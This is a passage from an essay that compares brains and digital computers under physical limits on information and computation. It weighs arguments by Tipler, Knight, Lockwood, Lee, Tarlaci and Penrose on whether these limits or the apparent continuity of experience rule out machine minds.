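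Most neuroscientists think the brain stores its memories in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, estimates this storage at 2.8 × 10^15 bits, or 350 terabytes, by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and by 4.7 bits per synapse. The 4.7 bits come from microscope studies that found about 26 distinguishable synapse strengths in one region of the brain. The 350-terabyte estimate is probably too high, because 7,000 is a figure for large neurons in the cortex, and 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, where most have far fewer connections. The cortex's 16 billion neurons alone would store about 5 × 10^14 bits.

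| What the estimate counts | Bits |
|---|---|
| One bit for each Planck-sized cube | 3.0 × 10^101 |
| Holographic bound | 7.8 × 10^67 |
| Bekenstein bound | 2.6 × 10^42 |
| The brain's whole mass turned into light | 3 × 10^31 |
| Ordinary entropy of the brain | about 6 × 10^26 |
| Synaptic storage | 5 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |

Gravity explains the first two gaps, because a sphere with a bit in every Planck-sized cube would collapse into a black hole. A black hole with a radius of 6.7 centimetres has a mass of 4.5 × 10^25 kilograms, about seven and a half times that of the Earth. The brain's mass is smaller by a factor of 3 × 10^25. Because the Bekenstein bound is proportional to mass, the brain's Bekenstein bound is lower than its holographic bound by the same factor.

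The Bekenstein bound is still far above the brain's real entropy because it counts the brain's entire mass-energy, E = mc². Nearly all of this energy is in protons and neutrons, and no chemical process can release it. Even if all of it were released, the entropy would be only 3 × 10^31 bits by Lloyd's formula for a computer made of light, which is about 50,000 times the living brain's entropy.

The last gap, a factor of at least 200 billion, has more to do with biology than with fundamental physics. Most of the brain's entropy comes from the random motion of molecules, which neurons can neither control nor read. By Knight's count, the brain has about 80 billion molecules per synapse, but each synapse stores less than five bits. Engineers could in principle store information much more densely with ordinary atoms. Sandberg describes a proposed molecular memory that needs about ten atoms per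 bit and holds 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. A brain-sized block would hold 6 × 10^24 bits, at least two billion times as much as the synapses.

### How fast brains and computers work

Under Margolus and Levitin's limit, a mass of 1.5 kilograms can make at most 8.1 × 10^50 changes per second. The number a brain makes depends on what counts as a change. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count each molecule of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse. They assume 10^11 neurons that fire ten times a second, with 1,000 synapses each and 10,000 molecules released per synapse, which comes to 10^19 operations per second. Counting only synapse firings gives 10^15, and counting only neuron firings gives about 10^12.

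In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler settled on an estimate of 10^13 operations per second for the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached the same figure by scaling up the processing done in the retina. Tipler also cited the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz, who assumed that simulating each neuron would take ten million operations per second and estimated 10^17 for the whole brain.

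The fastest computers of 2026 exceed most of these estimates. LineShine performed 2.198 × 10^18 calculations per second on a standard test, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). AI data centres are faster still, although they work with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the data centre of that name has the computing power of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the centre can perform about 1.5 × 10^21. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

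| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Physical maximum for 1.5 kilograms | 8.1 × 10^50 |
| Every molecule in a brain changing as fast as chemistry allows | about 5 × 10^40 |
| Bits that 20 watts can erase at body temperature | 7 × 10^21 |
| Colossus 2, 16-bit calculations at peak speed | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Brain, counting neurotransmitter molecules | 10^19 |
| LineShine, 64-bit calculations | 2.2 × 10^18 |
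| Brain, counting synapse firings | 10^15 |
| Brain, Tipler's estimate | 10^13 |

These operations aren't equivalent, since one multiplication in a chip changes many bits. But whichever unit is used, there is still a gap to the physical maximum, which again assumes that all of the brain's mass-energy is available for computing. Sandberg points out that a molecule changing state more than about 10^15 times a second would need more energy than its chemical bonds can withstand. If all 5 × 10^25 molecules in the brain changed at that rate, they would make 5 × 10^40 changes per second. A real brain is much slower because most of its molecules carry no signals, and those that do spend most of their time idle between neuron firings.

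Brains are much closer to the limit on heat. A brain uses about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second under Landauer's principle. Lloyd and Reilly's count of neurotransmitter molecules is only about 700 times lower. There was strong selection pressure to save energy but none to approach the Planck scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, enough to supply 47 million brains.

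### Two estimates of life's computing power

Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, argues that living things may compute much faster than estimates based only on neurons imply. If neurons do all the computing, at about 1,000 operations per second each, all the animals that ever lived performed about 10^40 operations. Kurian also counts computation by protein fibres found in all complex cells. Molecules in these fibres can share a single ultraviolet photon and release it together, much faster than one molecule could alone. Kurian's group has measured signs of this effect, called superradiance, at room temperature, and Kurian assumes a bundle of fibres can perform 10^13 operations per second.

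To extend this to all life, Kurian assumes that throughout the Earth's history, complex organisms have contained 465 billion tonnes of carbon, with a billionth of a gram of carbon and 100 fibres in each cell. This gives an upper limit of about 10^60 operations. Kurian notes that this is roughly the age of the universe divided by the Planck time, and the square root of the number of operations that the whole observable universe could have performed.

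The match is looser than it looks. Kurian's inputs give about 5 × 10^41 operations per second, or 7 × 10^58 over the Earth's 4.5 billion years. The universe's age in Planck times is 8 × 10^60, more than a hundred times the number of operations. The Planck time also has no role in how the fibres work, because their speed depends on how long the molecules take to release a photon. The match is therefore no evidence that life computes at the Planck scale.

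Energy is a bigger problem. If each operation used up one ultraviolet photon, life would need about 7 × 10^22 watts to work at Kurian's rate of 10^41 operations per second, or about 400,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurian calculates that a human brain working at its maximum rate would give off up to 100,000 watts, and suggests that it could do so only in pulses. The figure of 10^60 is therefore an upper limit that life can't have come near. The measurements also show only that the fibres emit light together, not that cells use the light to compute.

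Lloyd and Reilly tried to verify Kurian's result and got very different numbers. They count an operation whenever a chemical bond forms or breaks in a living thing. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts of sunlight, and changing a bond takes between a few hundredths of an electronvolt and a few electronvolts, so all life together performs 10^33 to 10^35 operations per second, or 10^50 to 10^52 over four billion years. Kurian gets a higher figure by counting what the fibres could do at top speed, not, as Lloyd and Reilly say, by assuming that all of life's mass-energy goes into computing. Lloyd and Reilly count only what life has the energy to do, so theirs is the better estimate of what has happened.

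They also estimate that one human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second, about as many as all the world's computers. The figure for the body seems too high. They assume that 1 to 10 per cent of the body's 100 watts goes into changing bonds, at 0.1 to 1 electronvolt each, which gives only 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 operations per second. The world's computing capacity has also grown. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, or about 1.5 × 10^22 calculations per second. The comparison is weak evidence about minds whichever figures are used, because it counts a bond broken in the liver the same as one broken in the brain.

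### Tipler's inference from the Bekenstein bound

Tipler's book contains the closest precedent for the argument from finite grain to machine minds. Tipler, a mathematical physicist, wanted to show that computers in the far future could bring every dead person back to life. He reasoned as follows:

1. According to quantum mechanics, a physical system is nothing more than its quantum state.
2. The Bekenstein bound allows a system of limited size and energy only finitely many states. A person who weighs less than 100 kilograms and fits inside a sphere of radius one metre needs at most 3 × 10^45 bits to describe, and so has at most about 10^(10^45) possible states.
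3. The rate of change is also finite, because a system can't change completely before light has had time to cross it. For a person, the maximum is 4 × 10^53 changes per second.
4. A human being is therefore "a finite state machine, and nothing but a finite state machine".
5. A Turing machine can store the table that describes any finite-state machine, and so can reproduce its behaviour exactly.
6. A perfect simulation of a person, which Tipler calls an emulation, is that person.

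The original bound still lacks a full proof, so Tipler was too confident when he considered the second step "as solid as the Rock of Gibraltar". But the argument needs only a finite bound, so it would hold even if the number were wrong by a factor of a trillion.

The fifth step also needs computable laws. Tipler debated this with Penrose over lunch at a conference in 1992. Penrose accepted the bound but argued that something beyond known quantum mechanics must guide the brain from one state to the next, because chance could not explain progress in mathematics. Tipler replied that any such influence would just be another input to the finite-state machine. That is true, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because no Turing machine can predict even a two-state machine whose input is uncomputable. Tipler needed a reason to think that the influence doesn't exist or is computable. He doubted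 that it exists, arguing that evolution by chance and selection had produced human beings and could produce mathematics too.

The size of a "large enough" computer also matters. A label that picks out one of the brain's possible states has up to 2.6 × 10^42 bits, and Sandberg's molecular memory could hold it in a ball about 100 kilometres across. But a classical computer might have to track a quantum amplitude for every possible state, and there could be 10^(7.8 × 10^41) of them. Krauss and Starkman's limit for an accelerating universe, about 10^120 bits, is negligible in comparison. The later discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating also counts against Tipler's proposal, which relied on an eventual collapse to provide unlimited computing power. A quantum computer could avoid tracking each amplitude separately because its own parts can be in blends of states. Lloyd and Reilly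 hold that such a machine could in principle efficiently simulate any quantum system of limited size and energy.

A copy of a mind probably doesn't need this much detail. Tipler agreed with Moravec that reproducing someone's "essential personality" would be good enough. Tipler estimated that this would require about 10^15 bits of memory and 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2000, which was nearly right, and a single H100 GPU is now a hundred times faster. A dozen large hard drives could store the 350 terabytes in Knight's higher estimate. But nobody can yet measure the strengths of all the synapses in a human brain, and knowing them would still not be enough to tell how each neuron responds to its inputs.

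Functionalism enters at the sixth step. Tipler argued that no experiment could tell an emulation from the original, but this is true only of experiments inside the simulation. Someone outside could tell them apart by weighing the computer. An earlier paper, *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (Tipler 1989), defined a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, meaning that it can hold a conversation as a human would. By that definition, the emulation is a person whatever the Bekenstein bound turns out to be.

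### The same limits for brains and machines

These limits depend only on mass, energy, size and temperature, not on whether a system is made of neurons or silicon. A 1.5-kilogram computer with a radius of 6.7 centimetres therefore has the same holographic bound, Bekenstein bound and maximum speed as a brain. Under these bounds a brain also has finitely many states, and people have experiences, so having finitely many states doesn't make experience impossible.

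Anyone who wants to use the Planck-Turing limit against machine minds would therefore need to find something that it rules out for computers but not for brains. A machine can even have the advantage, because it can be larger than a brain.

By the same symmetry, the limits can't be used to show that a machine does have a mind. A 1.5-kilogram ball of water has the same limits as a brain and about the same entropy, but presumably experiences nothing, so capacity is at most a necessary condition for a mind.

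### Whether a lifetime of experience fits in a brain

Knight argues that brains differ from digital computers because a lifetime of experience requires more information than a brain could hold if it were a classical digital computer. Knight assumes that if two experiences feel different, the brain must be in two different states.

Knight first estimates how many bits it takes to describe everything a person senses in one moment, which Knight calls a stimulus frame:

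| Sense | Bits per frame | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | 150,000 | 15,000 patches of skin with 10 bits each |
| Sight | 25,000 | compressed high-definition video, reduced a further tenfold |
| Hearing | 320 | compressed audio, reduced a further tenfold |
| Smell | 40 | a trillion distinguishable odours |
| Taste | 40 | set equal to smell |

The total is 175,400 bits, which Knight rounds up to 200,000. At 15 frames per second, a 100-year life contains 47.3 billion frames and 9.46 × 10^15 bits. This is 3.4 times Knight's figure for synaptic storage.

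A factor of 3.4 is small for estimates this rough, and some of Knight's choices inflate it. The calculation assumes the person never sleeps. It also compresses sight and sound heavily but leaves touch uncompressed, although neighbouring patches of skin usually feel similar things. Compressing touch by a factor of five would reduce the total to 2.6 × 10^15 bits, just under Knight's figure for the brain. Using the lower estimate of synaptic storage, which counts only the cortex, would instead widen the gap to a factor of 18. These estimates are therefore too rough to settle the matter, and the argument depends on whether the brain has to store all these frames.

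Knight thinks so because experience depends on the past. Someone drinking red wine on a beach stays relaxed if the previous sip was also red, but is surprised by the same taste if the previous sip was white. The present experience therefore depends on both the current frame and the previous one, and Knight concludes that specifying it takes at least twice as many bits. The previous experience depended in turn on the one before it. Knight argues that by the end of a life, specifying a single experience takes all 47.3 billion frames in order, whether or not the person remembers them.

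This confuses the number of possible histories with the number of possible present states. A two-state machine described in Tipler's book is a counterexample. It receives a string of 0s and 1s and changes state whenever it receives a 1, so its state shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Changing any one digit, however long ago it arrived, would change the machine's present state. After a billion digits there are 2^1,000,000,000 possible histories, but the machine needs only one bit of memory.

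Knight also says that the order of experiences matters, and this machine ignores order. Three states are enough to make order matter. The machine can read the digits as a binary number and keep only the remainder after division by three. Changing any one digit still changes the result, and so can reordering the digits, since 10 leaves a remainder of two and 01 a remainder of one.

The next state of a finite-state machine depends on both its current input and its current state, which carries forward whatever still matters from the past. Knight describes the usual computational model as one in which experience depends only on the current stimulus, but no ordinary computer works like that. In the wine example, the brain needs to retain only the fact that the last sip was white, or perhaps only an expectation of white wine, rather than a recording of the whole scene or of the previous forty years.

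All 9.46 × 10^15 bits would be necessary only if every possible history led to a different experience at the end. A person would then have to feel different today because one frame changed on an afternoon twenty years ago. Knight's estimate for each frame relies on what people can tell apart, so if the changed frame left only a trace too faint to notice, that trace would not count as a difference.

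Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't threaten the Planck-Turing limit, because the Bekenstein bound for a brain is nearly 3 × 10^26 times Knight's total. Knight suggests three possible explanations: consciousness may not come entirely from the brain, the brain may use non-classical processes such as quantum computation, or current estimates of its capacity may be too low. Quantum computation wouldn't obviously help, since a quantum bit has no more perfectly distinguishable states than an ordinary one. An error in the capacity estimate would be a far less drastic explanation for a gap of a factor of 3.4 than a mind outside the brain. For the present moment alone, Knight's figure for all the senses together is 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes.

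## Whether experience has a grain of its own

Knight's figure of 25 kilobytes is based on treating experience as a series of frames, each with a limited amount of detail. If that is correct, experience has a grain of its own, a smallest difference in how things look, sound or feel. This grain need not match the grain of anything underneath it. The physical world may have a grain near the Planck scale, and the brain processes that carry experience have a much coarser one, because neurons are separate cells that fire separate pulses of about a millisecond each.

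Experience doesn't seem to have a grain. A clear sky shades from one blue into another with no visible steps, and a siren's pitch rises without jumps. Philosophers use the term "grain problem" for the mismatch between this smoothness and the brain's separate parts.

### The grain problem

The problem goes back to Wilfrid Sellars's example of a pink ice cube in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962). A ladder consists of pieces of wood that are not ladders, because being a ladder is only a matter of the pieces' shapes and how they fit together. Sellars pointed out that pink seems different. The cube looks pink through and through, so every region of it, however small, looks pink too.

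According to physics, a pink ice cube is a collection of colourless particles. Philosophers since Descartes have therefore located the pink in the perceiver's sensation instead of the cube. But if the sensation is a state of the brain, the same problem arises again. A patch of colour can be divided into ever smaller patches of colour, but dividing a group of neurons eventually leaves single neurons. Sellars assumed, without argument, that every property of a system consists in the properties and relations of its parts. If so, no arrangement of neurons can be a smooth expanse of pink, and either brain science is incomplete or the pink doesn't exist anywhere in space and time.

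Sellars thought that only sensations raise this difficulty. Someone who follows a chess game abroad by telegraph knows what each piece does without knowing its shape or material. We similarly know our thoughts by the role they play, so thoughts could turn out to be events in neurons. By the same reasoning, a machine might think, and the open question would be whether it senses anything.

Sellars hoped that physicists would one day treat particles as features of a continuous process. Colour could then be an aspect of that process that appears only in brains. This solution fails if space and everything in it consist of separate pieces. It could still work if only information is limited, because such a limit is compatible with continuous fields.

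Lockwood's *The Grain Problem* divides the puzzle into three parts. First, the experience of a flawless violin note is far simpler than the activity of the billions of neurons behind it. Second, the brain has a three-dimensional layout that experience as a whole doesn't share. Third, the neurons that carry sound are much like those that carry sight, but hearing a bang is nothing like seeing a flash. Only the first part concerns grain in the strict sense.

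Lockwood argues that distance can't explain why the mind doesn't make out the brain's parts, because the mind is not separate from the brain and can't stand back from it. He therefore rejects the comparison with a newspaper photograph, whose black dots look like smooth greys at arm's length because the eye loses the detail.

Functionalists reply that experience depends on what the brain's parts do together, so detail below that level makes no difference. Lockwood objects that functionalism can't explain why any functional role should come with a quality such as pinkness. That is a serious objection, but it would apply equally if the brain had no fine detail, so a functionalist who can answer it faces no further obstacle from that detail.

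A related reply is that something can represent a smooth surface without being smooth. A computer file can describe a pink square with one colour code and the positions of its four corners, without an entry for each point inside. Daniel Dennett has argued that the brain likewise needn't fill in every part of a uniform surface. Lockwood's case against this depends on Bertrand Russell's idea that in consciousness we are directly aware of a piece of the brain as it is in itself. Anyone who doubts that idea can say the smoothness belongs to what the brain represents.

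Lockwood also considers whether the brain's separate parts might generate something new and continuous, as a ring of active points might produce an unbroken circular field. He doubts this because no known field is so much smoother than its source. He proposes instead that quantum mechanics has no fundamental level of description, so a coarse description of the brain can be as faithful as a fine one.

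### Structure that people don't notice

The grain problem would disappear if experience were less smooth than people think. In *The Microstructure of Experience*, Andrew Y. Lee (2019) argues that experiences could have parts too fine for their subjects to notice, much as a table has atoms. The usual objection is that an experience is exactly as it seems, so a pain that seems to have no parts has none. Lee replies that "seems" can describe either what an experience is like or what the person is inclined to judge about it. A hidden part would affect what the experience is like without leading the person to judge that it was there.

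The objection relies on the principle that anyone who attends to an experience can tell which smaller experiences make it up. Lee gives three counterexamples:

- **Pain.** Most people find pain simple. But people with pain asymbolia, a condition that follows damage to part of the brain, report that a hand in ice water hurts without being unpleasant. The standard explanation is that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a separate feeling of unpleasantness.
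- **Flavour.** A mango seems to have a single flavour, but pinching the nose removes the part that comes from smell.
- **A mosaic.** Someone who stares at the centre of a large mosaic of coloured squares can't identify every small experience of colour that contributes to the whole.

These cases count strongly against the principle, but they don't show that experience has a hidden fine structure. Anyone can notice the contribution of smell by pinching their nose, and Lee treats all three as borderline cases. He thinks whether finer structure exists is an empirical question that nobody can yet answer by testing.

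If such structure exists, Knight's figure is too low, because it counts only differences that people can detect. A simulation might also omit this structure, since Chalmers's argument from noise covers only a person's abilities. But Lee's argument doesn't indicate how fine the structure would be, so it gives no reason to look for it near the Planck scale.

### Indiscriminable shades

Psychologists measure the limits of perception by the just-noticeable difference, often defined as the change that people detect correctly in 75 per cent of trials. This threshold is easily mistaken for the size of a step in experience.

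Suppose three paint samples, A, B and C, are each slightly more orange than the one before. A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, but A looks different from C. This would be impossible if two samples looked the same only when they produced the same colour experience, because A's experience would be identical to B's, and B's to C's, so A's would be identical to C's.

The puzzle seems more natural with a long series, but Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, notes that any such series contains a set of three that raises the same puzzle. If a hundred patches run from red to orange and each looks the same as the next, one of them is the first to look different from patch 1. The patch just before it looks the same as both it and patch 1, although those two look different from each other. Speaks adds that it is not obvious that three such experiences could exist.

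Many philosophers, including Nelson Goodman and Michael Dummett, concluded that looking the same is not transitive, so A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, even though A and C look different. Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, argued that it must be transitive, because denying this would mean giving up what seem to be truisms, such as that if two things look the same and one looks red, so does the other. On this view, some neighbours in the series of a hundred patches must look different, even if nobody notices.

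Experience doesn't contradict this, because failing to notice a difference is not the same as noticing that there is none. B might also look slightly different beside A than it does beside C.

A spectrum that looks continuous doesn't need to contain strips that look uniform, either. Fara requires only that, for any amount of change, there is a width within which the colour appears to change by less than that amount. Suppose a band 100 millimetres wide appears to change steadily from red to orange, by 50 units in total. One millimetre of it appears to change by half a unit, and a hundredth of a millimetre by 0.005 units. The apparent change becomes arbitrarily small as the strip narrows, but it never reaches zero.

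de Clercq and Horsten (2004) defend the older view. They argue that people have finite powers of discrimination, so there must be series in which neighbours look the same and the ends look different. The dispute depends largely on what "look the same" means. If it means that a person can't tell two samples apart, de Clercq and Horsten are right. If it means that the samples produce identical experiences, Fara is right, because identity is always transitive.

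A just-noticeable difference can also arise in a system with no steps. Suppose the brain's response to colour varies continuously but with random noise, and a person judges which of two samples is redder by comparing the two noisy responses. If the person is right 75 per cent of the time at the just-noticeable difference, they will be right about 63 per cent of the time at half that difference and 57 per cent at a quarter, with accuracy falling gradually towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A response with tiny steps would give nearly the same results if the noise were larger than the steps, so these measurements can't show that experience is continuous either.

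### Smooth experience made of steps

Even people who could notice every detail of their experience might find a stepped experience smooth. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Lee compares the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 5, 7. Both consist of separate numbers, but only the second leaves out whole numbers. Similarly, if there are only fifty possible experiences of colour between a given red and a given orange, an experience that runs through all fifty in order leaves nothing out. A coarse digital image looks jagged because it leaves out shades between neighbouring pixels that we are able to see. If no experience of an intermediate shade were possible, there would be no gap to notice.

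Lee also argues that the continuous view makes most of experience inaccessible. If a sunset produced infinitely many colour qualities and a person could pick out only finitely many, they would be aware of "exactly 0%" of them. This is less convincing, because someone can recognise that a ramp is smooth without picking out each of its points. But Lee's main conclusion seems right: people can't tell by introspection whether an experience is continuous or discrete with no missing steps.

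Lee adds that if seeing an ice cube as smooth meant seeing it as infinitely divisible, a grainy physics would make the experience mistaken. But the experience seems accurate as long as a pink ice cube is there, so ordinary perception probably doesn't represent anything about the Planck scale.

### Experiments on discrete perception

Introspection has led people to opposite conclusions about whether experience is continuous. *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* (2015) contrasts the psychologist William James, who thought we experience change as continuous, with the Buddhist philosophers of the Abhidharma tradition, who held that a trained observer finds separate moments.

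In a 2003 review, Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch argued that continuous perception can't satisfactorily explain many experimental results, and that brain rhythms might divide perception into snapshots. If a snapshot lasts 100 milliseconds, two flashes 50 milliseconds apart should fall into the same snapshot half the time and look simultaneous. In 1981, Francisco Varela and colleagues timed pairs of flashes to the alpha rhythm, an electrical oscillation of about ten cycles a second. The same pair tended to look simultaneous at one phase of the rhythm and successive at another. Later attempts to reproduce the result failed.

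Another line of evidence is that wheels can seem to turn backwards. This happens in films because the camera takes separate pictures, but people occasionally see it in steady light too. In 2005 VanRullen, Leila Reddy and Koch found the illusion strongest when a repeating pattern passed a point about ten times a second, which would fit about 13 snapshots a second. Between snapshots the pattern would move forward by 10/13 of its spacing, which looks the same as moving back by 3/13. But Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman had shown in 2004 that two identical moving patterns, viewed together, reverse at different times. If the brain took snapshots of the whole visual field, both would reverse at once. The brain might sample each object separately, but then the snapshots would not be of experience as a whole.

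More recently, researchers have tested whether people with a faster alpha rhythm can tell two flashes apart at shorter intervals. Jason Samaha and Bradley Postle found in 2015 that they can. In 2022 Steffen Buergers and Uta Noppeney tested 20 people over several days and found no such effect, either between people or from moment to moment. Samaha and Vincenzo Romei combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found the relationship held overall. Even if the relationship is real, it doesn't prove perception is discrete, because a smooth rise and fall in sensitivity could also produce it.

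Michael Herzog and colleagues rely on postdictive effects, in which a later event changes how an earlier one looks. If a red disc flashes on the left and a green disc soon follows on the right, people may see a single disc move across and turn green on the way. The colour seems to change before the green disc appears, so the brain must construct the sequence afterwards.

In 2019 Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Adrien Doerig and Herzog tested how long such construction takes. They showed people a line followed by further lines on either side, which looked like two streams spreading outwards. If the top half of one line was slightly displaced, the other lines in the stream seemed to have the same displacement. If two lines had displacements, people saw a combination of the two and couldn't report either one separately. Displacements were combined in this way for up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the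 person. But two displacements close together in space and time did not combine if they fell into different windows. This is hard to explain with a window that slides smoothly through time, because such a window would combine any two events that were close enough.

Neuroscience News' *Is Consciousness Continuous or Discrete?* reports that in the model Herzog's group built on this work, discrete conscious perceptions follow long periods of unconscious processing. The unconscious processing can preserve fine timing even though the conscious perception arrives late. Technology Networks' *Is Consciousness Continuous or Discrete?* quotes Herzog as saying, "Consciousness is basically like a movie".

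The experiment is good evidence that the brain combines features in separate windows. It is weaker evidence that experience itself stops and starts, because people described what they saw only afterwards. They might have experienced each displacement briefly and lost it before they could report it. The windows also began when the lines appeared, so they don't follow a fixed clock, and they can last several times as long as the snapshots that the turning wheels suggest.

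Separate moments of perception would not have to resemble still pictures either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* describes a "retentional" model, in which a momentary experience represents a longer stretch of time, including events that have just passed. Phillips, in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, argues that the stream of consciousness normally has the same temporal structure as the events it presents, but Geoffrey Lee (2014), in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, denies that it must.

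### Milliseconds and the Planck time

All these windows are enormous compared with the Planck time.

| Interval | Length | Planck times |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the ears that helps to locate a sound | about 10 microseconds | 1.9 × 10^38 |
| Gap between Varela's flashes | about 50 milliseconds | 9 × 10^41 |
| One snapshot at 13 a second | 77 milliseconds | 1.4 × 10^42 |
| One cycle of the alpha rhythm | about 100 milliseconds | 1.9 × 10^42 |
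| Longest window for combining displaced lines | 450 milliseconds | 8.3 × 10^42 |

If a Planck time lasted one second, an alpha cycle would last about four trillion trillion times the age of the universe. The hearing example shows that timing differences much shorter than any proposed snapshot can affect what people perceive, but even these differences are 38 orders of magnitude longer than the Planck time.

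If experience is discrete, its steps therefore come from how brains work rather than from the smallest scale of physics. Computers can easily update more than 13 times a second, so speed would not prevent a machine from having such an experience. But updating at that rate doesn't by itself mean that a machine experiences anything.

Lee's work on continuity suggests why continuous experience wouldn't require a system with infinitely many states. He distinguishes the structure of a single experience from the range of possible experiences. A system with only two states might in principle have two experiences, each of a perfectly smooth spectrum. A finite number of states limits how many different experiences a system can have, but doesn't by itself determine what each one is like. Similarly, the short formula y = x² describes a curve with infinitely many points.

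If one brain could have infinitely many different experiences, that would conflict with the Planck-Turing limit. Finitely many physical states couldn't account for them all, so experience would have to depend on something else as well. No report or discrimination test could establish that a brain has infinitely many possible experiences, because people can give only finitely many different answers.

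Experience might also be continuous while its physical basis is not. Sellars rejected this because he assumed that a whole can have only the properties its parts and their relations provide. But if experience is continuous in this way, brains already produce it from separate parts, and a computer's separate parts do not by themselves rule it out.

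## Arguments that minds need detail a digital machine lacks

The same physical limits apply to brains and computers, so an argument against machine minds needs a further premise about something brains have and digital computers lack. Candidates include a soul, an uncomputable law of physics, a quantum state that nobody can copy, continuous signals and a living body.

These premises would have different consequences if they were true. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen objections by their degree of force:

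- Degree 1 objections deny that computation is enough for consciousness. A digital machine might still be conscious because of something else about it.
- Degree 2 objections allow that the right computation may be enough, but hold that digital machines are unlikely to achieve it in practice.
- Degree 3 objections hold that no digital machine could ever be conscious.

Someone can therefore reject computational functionalism and still accept that a computer could be conscious. Someone could also believe that consciousness is a kind of computation but deny that digital computers can be conscious, on the grounds that only analogue devices can perform that computation.

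### Tarlacı's ceiling

The neurologist Tarlacı (2026), in *Planck Time and the Chemical Soup*, comes closest to using the Planck scale against machine minds. Tarlacı starts from Ng's relation between speed, memory and the Planck time, and infers a limit that no technology can overcome. By contrast, Tarlacı describes the brain as a "chemical soup" of neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels, and says nobody knows how it produces awareness. Tarlacı then compares two views of consciousness. If it is a product of physical processes, engineers who understood those processes could build a conscious machine, but not if a person also has a metaphysical essence. Tarlacı doesn't choose between these views in the last pages, but concludes in the abstract that machines "cannot replicate the quantum–metaphysical foundation of human consciousness".

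This conclusion doesn't follow from the ceiling, because any limit the Planck time places on matter also applies to a soup of chemicals.

A classical computer would stay far below the ceiling even if it tracked every molecule in the brain, which counts against the reply that the soup is too complicated for such a computer to simulate. Tarlacı stresses the brain's complexity, with 86 billion neurons, 95 billion other cells and 2.5 trillion molecules in each cell. Suppose the computer tracked all of these molecules, including the water, and updated each one 10^15 times a second. It would make about 5 × 10^40 updates per second and, at 13 bits per molecule, need 6 × 10^26 bits of memory. Even if each update took a million operations, the square of the speed divided by the memory would be about 4 × 10^66 per second squared. Ng's limit on this quantity is about 10^86, and it doesn't apply to computers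 with separate parts.

Tarlacı also describes Ng's relation as a limit on speed multiplied by information, but the relation uses the square of the speed. If "speed" means how often each bit changes, the product without the square is the number of operations per second, which can exceed one per Planck time, as it does in Lloyd's one-kilogram computer.

The brain is therefore exempt because of the essence, which Tarlacı describes as divine and beyond direct physical measurement. If machines can't have this essence, even an infinitely fast machine would lack it, so the Planck time is irrelevant. Believing in something beyond the physical also doesn't settle whether machines can be conscious. As Campero and colleagues point out, Chalmers has argued that a law of nature could attach consciousness to any system with the right computational organisation, even if consciousness is not itself physical.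 A dualist who wants to exclude machines has to explain why the essence accompanies only neurons.

In a smaller argument in the same paper, Tarlacı objects to measuring the eye in megapixels, because the eye has no pixels and combines light with contrast, motion and context. But Tarlacı also reports that the retina has about 120 million rods and 6 to 7 million cones, so human vision starts with a finite number of detectors that sample light at separate points.

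### Penrose's argument from mathematics

Penrose proposes a physical rather than metaphysical difference between brains and computers. His argument starts with statements that a particular computation never ends. One example is the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares, because a computer searching for an exception would search forever. Suppose a single procedure, A, captured every method people can use to establish such statements. Gödel's and Turing's work shows how to construct from A another such statement, G, which is true if A is reliable but which A can't establish. Anyone who trusts A has reason to believe G, so their understanding goes beyond A. Penrose concludes that human understanding isn't computation.

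Gödel himself saw that the argument doesn't rule out a brain that runs an unknown algorithm, because nobody could construct that algorithm's G. Penrose answers that natural selection couldn't have given our ancestors an algorithm sophisticated enough for advanced mathematics, because advanced mathematics would have been no use to them. He thinks it could have given them a general capacity for understanding, which he believes requires awareness. Aaronson replies that arguments about what could not have evolved have often been wrong in biology.

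People also make mistakes. Aaronson says that he judges which mathematical systems are consistent by trial and error, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a computer from doing the same. Penrose responds that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that what matters is the ideal truth they can perceive. But a program can correct its errors too, and the claim that people perceive mathematical truth in some other way is what the argument was supposed to prove.

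The argument also seems to prove too much, because if it works, it threatens any exact law of the brain, whether computable or not. Penrose acknowledges that Gödel's reasoning also applies to a machine with an oracle, a hypothetical component that answers questions no Turing machine can. Human understanding would then have to go beyond this machine too, and he finds it hard to imagine how a physical theory could include such an ability. Aaronson adds that an oracle seems just as robotic as a Turing machine, so giving the brain one wouldn't make consciousness any less mysterious.

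### Collapse and gravity

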